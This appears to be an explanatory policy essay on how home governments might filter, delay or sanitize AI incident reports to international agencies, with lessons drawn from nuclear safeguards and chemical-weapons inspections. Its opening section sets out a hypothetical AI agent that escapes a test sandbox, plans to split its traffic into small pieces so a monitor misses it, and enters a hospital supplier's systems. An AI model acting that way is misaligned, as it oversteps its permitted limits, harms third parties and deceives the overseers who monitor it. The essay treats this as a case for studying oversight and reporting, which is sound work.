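# Governments that shield their AI companies from international reporting

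## How safety information travels from an AI developer to an international agency

A home state shields its AI companies when it uses its position to keep information about them from an outside body that is entitled to it or is seeking it. The home state is the country whose government has legal authority over a developer's headquarters and main operations. For most of the companies that build the strongest AI models, that is the United States or China. A government can shield by filtering (leaving out some facts), delaying (passing facts on too late for the recipient to act on them), or sanitizing (passing facts on in a form that hides how serious they are or where they came from).

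The problem predates AI because states, not companies, make treaties. An agency created by treaty therefore usually learns about a company from a declaration, a formal statement that a government must give the agency about activities on its territory. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks such declarations about nuclear material and inspects the sites to make sure that civilian programmes do not supply material for weapons. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in Paris is a group of mostly rich countries that agree on common economic rules and report to one another on how they apply them.

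AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. As of December 2026 no international agency can require a government or a company to report an AI incident, leaving aside the European Union, whose AI Office takes reports directly from developers under EU law. Several bodies come near the role:

- Twenty-nine countries agreed in July 2026 to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The Chinese state news agency's account of the agreement, Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), gives its aims as cooperation and global governance and mentions no duty to report.
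- The UN has a scientific panel of forty experts, which assesses evidence about AI but cannot demand any.
- The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. It is a line between two governments, with no agency at the end of it.

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a framework for AI risks within a year. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he wants independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Any description of the full reporting process for AI is therefore partly a forecast, because the first steps exist in national and state law but the last steps have to be inferred from treaties on other technologies.

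### One incident, from log to file

Suppose that a company is testing an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself. The test runs in a sandbox, a set of machines cut off from the internet. The agent gets out through a badly configured download server and uses a leaked password to enter the systems of a hospital supplier in a neighbouring country. Nine hours later, an engineer notices the traffic and shuts the agent down. Nobody is hurt. This example is invented, but OpenAI's agents did break out of a test and into another company's systems in the summer of 2026.

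The developer's log contains nearly everything an outsider would want to know, including the flaw in the sandbox, the supplier's address, and a passage of the agent's written reasoning. In that passage, the agent acknowledges that its instructions forbid leaving the sandbox and proposes sending the traffic in small pieces so that the monitor won't detect it. The log also contains traces of a similar attempt eleven days earlier, which nobody followed up.

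The first report is an internal memo that engineers write from the log. Managers and lawyers then decide how significant it is. Much depends on whether the developer keeps the raw log through this stage. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research institute GovAI, recommends that regulators specify which data developers must preserve. It also recommends that reporting rules cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, such as this one.

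Next the company reports to its home state, if the law requires it to. A developer under California's law has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Laws in New York and Illinois that take effect at the start of 2027 shorten the 15-day deadline to 72 hours. Fischer and Presta (2026) set out these deadlines in *AI Goes Off Script* and add that the definitions are narrow and that no breakout so far has clearly met them. A company might therefore lawfully never report a break-in abroad that injured no one.

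If the report reaches the government, officials review it before anything goes abroad. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), a White House task force decided in October 2026 that Emil Michael, who heads research and engineering at the Pentagon, would work out how American developers should report incidents to the federal government. Defence officials may well be the quickest and most competent readers available, but they also have more reason than most to classify what they read.

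Finally, the government sends a declaration, and the agency's staff open a file. They look for similar cases from other countries, question the home state and warn everyone else. The warning is the chain's main purpose. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a local failure could spread from one organisation or country to others.

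Things can go wrong at any of these steps:

| Step | Filtering | Delay | Sanitizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log to company memo | The attempt eleven days earlier drops out, and a pattern becomes a one-off | Staff write nothing until the investigation ends, and the system overwrites older logs | Evasion of a monitor becomes "unexpected network behaviour" |
| Company to home state | The company omits the agent's reasoning as proprietary | Lawyers start the clock when they classify the event, days after its discovery | The hospital supplier becomes "an external endpoint" |
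| Review inside the government | The defence ministry strikes out the fact that it uses the same model | The file waits for five ministries to clear it | Officials replace the developer's name with "a domestic operator" |
| Government to agency | The declaration omits the neighbouring country, which therefore gets no warning | The incident goes into the annual declaration, seven months later | The entry reads "contained cyber incident, no injuries" |

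In the worst case, the agency receives one line, seven months old, about a contained cyber incident at a domestic operator. The line may be entirely true, but staff cannot match it to a similar case elsewhere because it omits the attempt to evade the monitor, which is the detail that would have matched. They also cannot tell it from an honest one-line report of a trivial fault. The people at each step could probably defend their own cut in good faith, since each removed only a little and none saw what the others had removed.

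Strictly speaking, shielding covers only what a government removes from a company's report before passing it to the international agency. What the company leaves out of its report to its own government is ordinary under-reporting. A regulator with access to the company's logs can find those omissions and fine the company, but no authority has similar power over the government.

### Why a government might shield

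Governments have an obvious economic motive to shield a large AI developer, which brings jobs, tax revenue and foreign investment. The developer may also be a national champion, a company whose success its government treats as a national interest. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) applies the term both to laboratories that a government singles out for financial and regulatory support and to those that merely benefit from a general wish to see them grow. One example it gives is Mistral AI. French officials devoted substantial resources at the 2025 Paris AI summit to promoting the company's abilities and attracting capital. A ministry that has sought investors for a company will be reluctant to sign a declaration that alarms them.

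Governments may also withhold safety information to protect a military advantage. Frazier describes governments that integrate AI into their armed forces and steer its development towards national security. If the defence ministry runs the same model that escaped, a frank account of how the model evaded a monitor would also reveal a weakness in the ministry's systems.

Embarrassment is probably an underrated motive, because it applies even to a government with no national champion and no military stake. A full report on the invented incident would also reflect on the regulator, since it would show that there had been a warning eleven days before, and either that the law did not cover the test or that it did and nobody checked. According to GovAI, Californian officials had to explain that the real breach of summer 2026 fell below their state's reporting threshold.

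Another fear is that rival states will read the file. An agency's staff and governing board come from its member states, some of which compete with the developer's home country. They might learn how to repeat the break-in, or they might misunderstand it. A text published by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that great powers that already distrust each other could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. This worry is serious, but it supports early reporting at least as well as silence. The neighbouring country may find the intrusion in the hospital supplier's systems anyway, and a hostile explanation will look more plausible if it has had no notice by then.

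### Telling shielding from legitimate secrecy

Governments should withhold some information. A workable test is to count withholding as shielding when the fact bears on the agency's question and the government could have shown it in a protected form. If an AI agent has escaped, for example, the agency may want to know how it got out and whether the same thing could happen elsewhere.

- **The model's weights**, the numbers that make up the trained system, do not bear on that. Neither do training costs or customer lists. These are confidential business information, company facts whose disclosure would help competitors, and the government may keep them back.
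- **The exact flaw in the download server** does bear on it, and a protected form exists. Inspectors can examine the flaw at the company's office and take no copy, while the version that goes to member states names only the type of flaw. Diplomats call inspection under such agreed limits managed access. Leaving the details out of the circulated version is legitimate; refusing to let anyone see them is not.
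- **The passage of reasoning about the monitor** is close to the heart of the matter. An inspector could read the original and confirm a summary, so a government that removes the passage altogether is shielding.
- **The defence ministry's use of the model** depends on how far the question reaches. It has little to do with how the agent escaped. It has a good deal to do with where else the same failure could occur, and there a bare statement that the model is also in government use would be enough.

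The test also applies to timing. A two-sentence first notice contains almost nothing that needs protecting, so a long security review is a poor reason to withhold it.

The test does not settle every case well. If the agent was working on a secret military task, the task may be relevant but impossible to report safely in any form. Withholding it is then not shielding, but the government can still tell the agency that something is missing. More fundamentally, the home state is often the only party able to apply the test, since the agency cannot judge the relevance of a fact it has never seen. The test also requires the agency to have a definite question, because under a vague mandate a government can argue that almost nothing is relevant. At a Security Council meeting in September, Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the UN panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting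 mechanism, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Without that definition, governments can honestly disagree about what they must report to the agency.

### Should reports go through governments at all?

One practical reason to route reports through a company's home government is that it can order the company to hand over its logs and punish it for refusing. An international agency has no police or courts. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, points out that even the IAEA can only inspect, evaluate evidence and make recommendations to the UN Security Council and member states, and enforcement then depends on what those states want. Reporting through the home government also gives the other treaty members one accountable party, which can still answer for a false declaration it signed after the company has merged,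 moved or gone bankrupt. Finally, someone has to remove the working details of a break-in from a report before dozens of delegations read it, and the home government can do this.

Sovereignty may matter more than any of this, because governments decide whether the agency exists. Michael Kratsios, who advises the White House on science, told the September Security Council meeting that talks between countries about AI must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) reports that the countries calling for stronger international oversight of the most powerful AI systems that month did not include the United States or China. A treaty that bypassed governments could easily end up with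 many members and hardly any leading developers to report on.

The home state, however, has a conflict of interest, because it has much to lose from the report and controls what goes into it. If the agency has no other source, nothing limits that control. Each review also takes time and leaves officials who never saw the log to describe a technical failure. Some home states will lack the people to do the job honestly even if they want to. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* similarly argues that an agreement between US and Chinese leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" without agencies that can evaluate models and define thresholds.

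The record so far gives little reason to rely on official reporting alone. According to GovAI, the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI firms' disclosures, the companies that agents had breached and government evaluators. None of these sources was a mandatory report, although several jurisdictions already required them. Companies can also contact international bodies directly. OpenAI notified UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, of activity that had targeted UNCTAD's system more than 16,000 times, according to Arete News' *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (2026). Because UNCTAD was the target, the case is weak evidence that companies would be as forthcoming with an inspector.

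On balance, the arguments for reporting through governments justify giving them a large role, but the case for making them the only route is much weaker. A home state can still compel a company, and still answer for its own declaration, when the agency also receives an account directly from the company. Security review and sovereignty are harder to reconcile with this second account because they are reasons to object to direct reporting.

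### Why both have to be truthful

If a developer sends its complete log to the ministry on the first day but the ministry sanitizes it before passing it on, the agency is no better informed than if the developer had lied. The developer may be unable to correct the agency's file, because the government can classify the log and make disclosing it a crime. If candour brings the developer awkward questions at home and no benefit abroad, it will probably disclose less in its next memo.

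Suppose the government is honest, but the developer deliberately leaves the earlier attempt and the evasion of the monitor out of its report. The ministry promptly passes the report on unchanged, and the agency gets a false account with a government's signature on it, which makes it more persuasive than a company press release. The ministry's honesty doesn't prevent this unless its staff can read the raw logs and know what to look for in them.

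Agreement between the company's account and the government's proves little, because the government's is mostly a copy of the company's. To check them, the agency needs a way to learn facts without relying on the home state, such as an inspection, another government or a whistleblower. Wasil recalls that whistleblowers revealed Iran's secret nuclear programme, and that the IAEA then inspected and found a violation. In the invented incident, the most promising independent source is the hospital supplier, whose servers kept their own record of those nine hours in a country where the developer's home state cannot classify it.

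## Nuclear safeguards: industrial secrets and gaps in state declarations

The IAEA has been checking governments' accounts of their own nuclear industries since 1962, when it carried out its first inspection at a research reactor in Norway (Roehrlich 2018, *Negotiating Verification*, a history that draws on the agency's archives). These checks, known as safeguards, combine accounting, measurement and inspection. Several proposals for an AI agency would copy the IAEA. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, every member without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. The resulting contracts between each state and the IAEA are called comprehensive safeguards agreements (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues 2026, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*).

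### How the accounts reach Vienna

Safeguards begin with bookkeeping at the plant. The operator divides the site into "material balance areas", drawn so that staff can measure everything that crosses their boundaries, and records each batch that enters or leaves. The operator also takes a periodic inventory of the material present. The difference between the records and the inventory is called "material unaccounted for".

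Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg. Its books should show 190 kg. If staff find 189.6 kg, the missing 0.4 kg may mean nothing, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks to pipes. The agency has little reason to worry if the combined measurement error is half a kilogram, but good reason to ask questions if it is a tenth of a kilogram.

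Operators report to their state, which compiles their figures through a national accounting system and submits them to the IAEA. Under *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the IAEA's model for these agreements, a state has 30 days after the end of a month to report that month's changes in inventory, and 30 days after a stocktake to report the result. If it believes that more material than an agreed limit may have gone missing, it must send a special report without delay.

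Inspectors then compare the state's reports with the operator's records, which can expose a government that altered an honest operator's figures. They also measure the material themselves, take duplicate samples and test the plant's instruments, which can expose an operator who lied to the government. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. So the system doesn't assume that either party is truthful, at least about material listed in the records.

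Nuclear material accounting works because plutonium that has left a plant must have gone somewhere, and a government cannot change the weight of a fuel rod by editing its records. An AI developer's log lacks this physical check, since somebody can delete an entry without creating a shortfall anywhere else. Even for plutonium, though, the method has a large gap, because it cannot reveal the loss of material that was never recorded.

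### What West Germany and Japan wanted

The NPT contained little detail about how inspection would work, so in 1970 the IAEA set up a Safeguards Committee to draft the model agreement. Representatives of about fifty states met 82 times between June 1970 and March 1971, according to Vestergaard's *The History of the Starting Point* (2016).

West Germany and Japan had argued for years that inspectors might act as industrial spies. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French physicist who chaired the IAEA's board, explains the grievance in *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*. Both countries were giving up nuclear weapons and wanted in return to compete freely in civilian nuclear power. Their main competitors included the nuclear powers, whose plants the treaty exempted from inspection. In 1967 the United States and Britain offered to open their civilian plants to inspectors so that they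 would run the same risk. The Soviet Union refused to do the same. Goldschmidt was unimpressed by the offer and compared the two governments to a traveller who may decide which of his suitcases customs officers open, because they would still choose which plants to exempt on security grounds.

Both countries had leverage in the committee. Other states feared a West German bomb more than any other, so a safeguards agreement that West Germany refused to sign would have been nearly worthless. Japan had the most experience of hosting inspections, and its delegate told the committee that safeguards should not become "Big Brother's watch over everybody's shoulder". Roehrlich counts the two among the states that shaped the result most distinctly, along with the United States and the Soviet Union. A future AI agency would face a worse version of this problem, because the countries it most needed as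 members would have the most valuable companies to protect.

Much of the argument was about how the IAEA would know where a country's nuclear material was. Myron Kratzer, an American official, wanted the agency to have as much information as possible, but the other delegations did not agree. South Africa, in contrast, proposed that inspectors deal only with material that a state had reported. Otto Lendvai of Hungary objected that each state would then decide on its own what to declare, and most delegations agreed.

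The committee compromised: the IAEA would rely on states' declarations but would have the right to scrutinise them. The extent of that right stayed vague, and the delegates even deleted the definition of "verification" from the glossary. Many spoke of a "climate of confidence". Roehrlich finds this phrase mostly among industrialised Western countries and uranium producers, which worried about intrusion and industrial secrets.

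This lobbying for a national industry narrowed what an international agency could find out, though it did not yet shield a particular fact. The commercial worry was real, because West Germany was then joining Britain and the Netherlands in a venture to enrich uranium with centrifuges, a technology that competitors would have liked to see. But a dishonest state can also use a limit that honest states negotiate to protect their companies, so the wording of the clauses is important.

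### The secrecy clauses

The IAEA's model agreement protects industrial information in four main ways:

- **Industrial secrets.** The agency must take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. It may not pass what it learns to any other state, organisation or person. The exceptions are its own Board of Governors, the member states' representatives who supervise it, and staff who need the information for their work. Publishing even summary figures on a country's material requires a decision of the Board and the consent of the states concerned.
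- **Minimum information.** The agency may require only the minimum of information consistent with carrying out its responsibilities. For a plant, that means the minimum necessary to safeguard the material in it.
- **Sensitive designs.** A state can ask inspectors to read particularly sensitive design information on its own premises. It need not send the documents to Vienna, provided that they stay available for another look.
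- **Strategic points.** On routine visits, inspectors may go only to places that the state and the agency have agreed in advance, and to the records. They choose these points so that measurements from all of them together are enough to verify the flow of material. At a state's request, the agency may also treat a commercially sensitive step as a separate balance area, and measure what goes in and comes out without looking inside.

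The state also has some control over the visits. It can reject a proposed inspector and send officials to accompany those it accepts. Inspectors normally give between a day and a week's notice, although some routine inspections may be unannounced.

The agency may also do only a limited amount of routine inspection. For a plant that handles plutonium, the yearly maximum in inspector-days is 30 × √E, where E is the plant's stock or annual throughput of plutonium in kilograms, whichever is larger. For small plants the maximum is 450 days. A plant with 400 kg can therefore receive up to 600 inspector-days a year, while one with four times as much plutonium (1,600 kg) can receive only twice as many (1,200).

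The rules on designs and strategic points are good ones. They establish how sensitive facts will be protected before any dispute begins, so a state can no longer plausibly claim that it must choose between secrecy and disclosure. A lesser-known provision on military use does the same. A state may take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military purpose other than explosives, such as submarine fuel. It must tell the agency the amount and composition of the material, so the agency knows how much is outside safeguards, but inspectors get no classified knowledge of the activity.

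The minimum-information rule is more troublesome, because how much information the agency needs depends on how one interprets its responsibilities. If it only has to confirm that declared material is still where it should be, inspectors need fairly little. If it must also check whether the declaration is complete, they may need to see laboratories that supposedly contain no nuclear material. A government will prefer the narrow interpretation whether it is protecting a secret or just finds inspectors a nuisance.

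If the IAEA considers a state's information inadequate, it can seek a special inspection at other locations. It must first consult the state, and if they disagree, the matter goes to the Board, which can demand urgent action. Werner Ungerer, the West German delegate, called this the most delicate area of the whole process. A special inspection amounts to a public accusation, which is hard to make on suspicion alone, and Roehrlich notes that the IAEA has almost never used this power.

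The IAEA's duty of confidentiality would also suit an AI agency badly if copied unchanged. The IAEA mostly reaches one conclusion about each country, which it can publish in a sentence without revealing how any plant works. An AI agency would have to tell other countries enough about a failure for them to prevent similar ones.

### Euratom: an intermediary above the state

The members of the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) had their own reporting system before the NPT existed. In their countries, nuclear operators report to the European Commission, which has its own inspectors. The Commission then reports to the IAEA, so a German plant's figures reach the agency through officials who do not work for the German government.

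Euratom's members without nuclear weapons wanted this system to replace IAEA inspection altogether. The Soviet Union objected that this would let the Germans, to some extent, inspect themselves. Goldschmidt writes that Euratom's safeguards were eventually treated as equivalent to a national accounting system, whose findings the IAEA would verify as it did everywhere else.

Putting that into practice took years. The European Commission (1979) described "lengthy and difficult discussions" with the IAEA that led to some delicate compromises, including sending inspectors from both bodies together in "joint teams".

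The arrangement makes it much harder for a single home state to filter reports, since a ministry in Bonn or Rome cannot rewrite a report that it does not compile. But the Soviet complaint still has some merit, because an intermediary whose members are allies and share an industry could come to protect that industry as a government would. The two sides agreed that the IAEA would accept the intermediary's accounts and keep its own right to measure.

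### Brazil's screened centrifuges

In 2004, two of the model agreement's aims came into conflict at a new uranium enrichment plant in Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier atoms drift outwards, leaving the gas near the centre richer in uranium-235, the isotope that fuels reactors. Long chains of centrifuges, called cascades, repeat the step. Brazil said it would stop at 5% uranium-235, which is suitable for power stations, but cascades can also continue to the much higher levels a bomb requires.

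A state company, Indústrias Nucleares do Brasil, owned the enrichment plant, and the navy had designed its centrifuges. Brazil's science ministry acknowledged that inspectors visiting in February and March had been able to see everything except the centrifuges, according to Agência Brasil, the government's news agency. The operator had put panels around them. Brazilian officials claimed that the design used two magnetic bearings where others used one, and that this was worth hiding from competitors. The IAEA wanted a better view to make sure nobody was diverting uranium.

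The foreign ministry defended the panels in language similar to that of the model agreement. In a statement that Agência Brasil (2004) reported in April, the ministry said it accepted effective control of the nuclear material and also wanted to protect its technological secrets and commercial interests. It added that the joint Brazilian-Argentine inspection agency had already accepted its proposed procedures.

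The Arms Control Association reported that on 19 October Brazil let inspectors see the centrifuges' pipes and valves but kept the other parts hidden behind panels. The inspectors returned in November to check the plant's design, and a few days later Brazil and the IAEA reached an agreement in principle. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said it would allow "credible inspections" and protect Brazil's commercial interests, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005).

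Under the apparent terms described in Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test*, Brazil could cover the bearings in the first part of the plant, which had four cascades, but had to redesign the casings for later parts. Under the same terms, the IAEA added seals and surveillance where uranium gas enters and leaves the cascades.

This is managed access, though it is not called that, and it works much like chemical-weapons inspections of private plants. Inspectors treat the covered machines as a closed box. If they measure all the uranium that goes in and comes out, they do not need to know how the bearings work.

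Critics doubted that the box was closed. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* describes a hidden connection that would let Brazil stockpile enriched uranium while inspectors thought the plant was merely inefficient. If all the uranium came from declared stocks, the accounts would eventually show a loss. The scheme would be much harder to detect if the operator also fed in undeclared uranium. Seeing the pipes therefore mattered more than seeing the bearings, because inspectors who can see every pipe have a chance of noticing one that should not be there.

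The Wisconsin Project also points out that the IAEA had already let the Brazilian navy screen centrifuges from view at a small pilot plant for several years. Brazil could then ask why Resende should be different, although a full-sized plant could make enough material for dozens of bombs a year. An agency that grants an exception at a small site should probably expect a request for the same exception at a large one.

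On the evidence available, this was mainly a dispute over the rules rather than a case of Brazil shielding its company. Brazil said openly what it was hiding and why, and the hidden part had little bearing on whether uranium was being diverted. Persistent rumours held that Brazil was really hiding the machines' origin, perhaps a German or Pakistani design it had acquired covertly. If the rumours were true, the panels concealed something that inspectors would very much have liked to know. Squassoni and Fite report the rumours without endorsing them, and see no reason to question Brazil's basic commitment to remaining free of nuclear weapons.

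The timing helped the IAEA because Brazil wanted to start the plant and needed an agreed inspection plan to do so. Delay therefore hurt the side that was keeping the secret. AI developers can generally train and release a model without any international agency's approval, so their governments would face no such pressure.

### Japan's missing 640 kilograms

Some Japanese reactors burn mixed-oxide fuel (MOX), which contains plutonium. An expert can extract the plutonium fairly easily before the fuel has been in a running reactor, but irradiation makes the fuel so radioactive that extraction becomes far harder. Anyone counting plutonium that could go into weapons therefore wants to know how much of it is unirradiated.

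Between 9 and 12 March 2011, workers loaded MOX fuel containing 640 kg of plutonium into a reactor at Genkai, in southern Japan. The Fukushima disaster began on 11 March, and the Genkai reactor did not restart. The fuel stayed there unused until workers removed it in March 2013. During that time, Japan's published plutonium figures did not include it in any category, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *An error in Japan's civilian plutonium declarations* (2014). The omission affected Japan's 2012 and 2013 reports to the IAEA, which gave figures for the end of 2011 and the end of 2012. Masafumi Takubo, a member of the panel and not an inspector, reported the omission on his own nuclear information website.

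News stories put the unreported amount at about 80 bombs' worth, and Chinese media reported on the case. An official at the Japan Atomic Energy Commission told The Japan Times (2014) that fuel inside a reactor was exempt from the reporting requirement, even if the reactor was idle, because the commission considered it already "being used". Experts consulted by the newspaper called the failure to report the fuel an "inappropriate omission".

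These reports were voluntary. Nine countries (the five recognised nuclear powers, Belgium, Germany, Japan and Switzerland) had agreed to publish their civilian plutonium stocks in a common format, separately from the confidential accounts safeguards require. Arms Control Law's *Did Japan Violate its Safeguards Obligations through Failure to Report Plutonium?* (2014) reproduces the IAEA's response. The agency confirmed that Japan had supplied all the information its safeguards agreement required, that the Genkai fuel was under safeguards, and that nobody had diverted material. It declined to comment on what the voluntary reports should contain, because that was for the participating countries to decide.

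Japan added the 640 kg back to its reported plutonium stock in September 2014. According to the panel's *Japan's 2013 plutonium report* (2014), the reported stock inside the country rose by 1,538 kg in one year, but only 901 kg of that was a new delivery. Most of the rest had already been at Genkai.

The IAEA had the information, so this was not a case of shielding from the agency. The error most likely came from an accounting convention that nobody revised when the reactors stayed off. The convention made sense in normal times, when fuel loaded into a reactor becomes irradiated within weeks. After Takubo found the gap, the commission defended it for a time, which turned an error into a dispute over the rules. Other governments and the public had the wrong number. The IAEA's data would have revealed the mistake, but the agency was bound to confidentiality and had no authority over the voluntary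 figures. An AI agency that published governments' voluntary reports while keeping its own files confidential could easily end up in the same position.

### South Korea's undeclared experiments

The South Korean case is much harder to explain innocently. On 23 August 2004 the government told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had secretly enriched uranium with lasers four years earlier. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) describes what inspectors then found.

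The scientists started with 3.5 kg of natural uranium metal and produced only about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. Its enrichment averaged 10.2% and peaked at 77%, far above what South Korea's power stations would use. The original metal came from a batch of about 154 kg that the country had made in the 1980s, also without reporting it.

In 1981 scientists in Seoul also produced about 0.7 grams of plutonium by irradiating a small fuel assembly, containing 2.5 kg of depleted uranium, in a research reactor for 82 days. The next spring they dissolved the assembly to study how to separate the plutonium from the uranium. South Korea expected the resulting solution to contain less than 40 milligrams of plutonium. If 640 kg of plutonium is enough for 80 bombs, one bomb takes about 8 kg, more than ten thousand times what the assembly contained.

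The paperwork was false. An inventory dated 31 May 1982 listed the assembly as still in the reactor after scientists had already dissolved it. In 1983 South Korea reported it to the IAEA as a discarded assembly that had never been irradiated. The agency's efforts to learn the truth took almost seven years:

| Date | The IAEA's step | South Korea's response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1997 | Finds two particles of irradiated uranium with plutonium in samples from the Seoul site | The IAEA does not raise the matter until 1999 |
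| December 1999 | Opens consultations about the particles | Acknowledges no plutonium separation |
| December 2002 | Asks to visit the institute's laser centre | Refuses |
| April 2003 | Asks again | Refuses again |
| December 2003 | Asks for an explanation after further samples confirm the plutonium | Admits the experiment in a letter of 31 March 2004 |
| March 2004 | Visits the laser centre | Forbids environmental samples and maintains that the laser enrichment programme used no nuclear material |
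| August 2004 | Receives South Korea's first declaration under newer, broader rules | Discloses the laser enrichment |

Even the August declaration was incomplete. Inspectors uncovered some of the uranium conversion work themselves. In October, after the agency asked about information in open sources, South Korea disclosed another enrichment experiment, which had run from 1979 to 1981.

The government said that all of this had happened without its knowledge or permission. It said that the institute's president alone had authorised the laser experiments, which involved some 14 scientists, and that officials had discovered them only in June 2004. This is possible, since the government disclosed the laser enrichment voluntarily, and a ministry that trusts a laboratory may repeat its denials in good faith. But the government itself twice kept inspectors out of the laser centre and then barred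 them from taking samples there, when a few swabs might have settled the question.

It seems fair to conclude that South Korea failed to report material and activities that its safeguards agreement covered, rather than making an accounting slip or disputing what the rules meant. The refusals of access also seem to have amounted to shielding in effect, because the government used its control of its territory to keep a relevant fact from inspectors who were looking for it. It remains unproven whether officials knew what they were protecting. In the government's favour, the IAEA had requested the two visits as a "transparency measure", which South Korea could lawfully refuse at the time.

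The South Korean laboratory and the company at Resende both belonged to the state, so neither case shows directly how a government treats a private developer with shareholders and foreign competitors. The South Korean case does show that a national accounting system is of little use when the officials who run it cannot, or will not, check a prestigious institute's assurances.

The IAEA's Board discussed the report on 26 November 2004 and chose not to refer the matter to the UN Security Council. In a conclusion published by the IAEA (2004), the chair called the failure to report "of serious concern" but noted that the quantities were not significant, that there was no sign of continuing experiments, and that South Korea was cooperating and had taken corrective action.

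Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) contrasts the agency's leniency toward South Korea with its treatment of Iran, on which it reported in the same week. The article argues that Iran faced endless investigation, although South Korea had enriched uranium to a level that suggested an interest in weapons and Iran had not. The Board had a defensible reason for leniency, since punishing a country that has just opened its laboratories would discourage others from doing the same. The small quantities involved are a weaker reason, because laboratory experiments are small by nature and mainly produce knowledge. Leniency also meant that South Korea faced few consequences for seven years of denial and delay.

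### What the Additional Protocol added

South Korea made its August declaration under an Additional Protocol, which supplemented its safeguards agreement and had come into force that February. The IAEA had approved the model text for these protocols in 1997 in response to events in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that the Iraqi government had run a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was checking its declared material. Iraq's accounts had been more or less in order, but they left out the programme.

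The protocol is an attempt to find out whether a declaration is complete as well as correct. A state that accepts it must declare a much wider range of activities, including:

- research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material;
- uranium mines;
- factories that make centrifuge parts;
- exports of specialised equipment.

The state must also describe every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can normally visit these places with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' notice if they are already on the site for another inspection. They may take swabs, which can pick up particles of uranium or plutonium years after an experiment.

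Broader access put companies' secrets at greater risk, so the drafters wrote managed access into the text. A state can, for instance, cover sensitive equipment during a visit, but it cannot use managed access to keep inspectors out altogether.

The protocol closed the gap that South Korea had used. Before it took effect, the government could say that its laser programme involved no nuclear material and therefore fell outside the agency's remit. Afterwards it had to declare such research even if no nuclear material was involved, and false statements about it became much riskier. Inspectors entered the laser centre the month after the protocol came into force, and the enrichment came to light five months later. The Board said that the case demonstrated the protocol's usefulness, but the first sign of the plutonium came from a swab taken in 1997 under the older rules.

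For countries with both agreements in force, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion", which means it has found no sign of diversion or of undeclared material and activities. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2015) reported that Japan received this conclusion for 2014, the year of the Genkai controversy. Arms Control Law remarked in 2014 that no country had ever lost the conclusion, and that neither agreement contains criteria for granting or removing it. An agency with no defined way to withdraw a favourable conclusion may be reluctant to notice new problems.

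The protocol is also optional. The Arms Control Association reported that Brazil had refused to sign one by the time of the Resende dispute, despite requests from the IAEA and the United States. Squassoni and Fite quote a Brazilian diplomat who argued in May 2004 that an open democracy with a strong record of keeping its commitments did not need the extra measures. Three months later South Korea, a democracy that others had expected to follow the rules strictly, disclosed its laser experiments.

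## Chemical and biological weapons treaties: protecting American industry from inspection

Most chemical plants, unlike the nuclear sites in Brazil and South Korea, belong to private companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, bans chemical weapons and provides for international inspections of commercial plants to check that nobody is making them there. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The United States helped design the chemical inspections, then restricted them on its own territory. In 2001 it rejected a plan to inspect biological sites, partly to protect companies' secrets.

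### From the plant to The Hague

Each member government must set up a "national authority" to deal with the convention's agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation*, American plants send their declarations to the Commerce Department, and the State Department, which is the national authority, forwards them to the OPCW. Inspectors then visit some of the plants and compare what they find with what the government declared.

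What a plant must report depends on how easily its chemicals could become weapons. The convention sorts the most worrying ones into three lists, or schedules. These are the main thresholds, as given in the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress:

| Category | Example | Yearly production that triggers a report | Notice of a routine inspection |
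|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents and their final ingredients | Sarin | 100 grams | 24 hours |
| Schedule 2: other key ingredients, with some commercial use | Thiodiglycol | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3: older agents and ingredients that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 120 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Methanol | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 120 hours |

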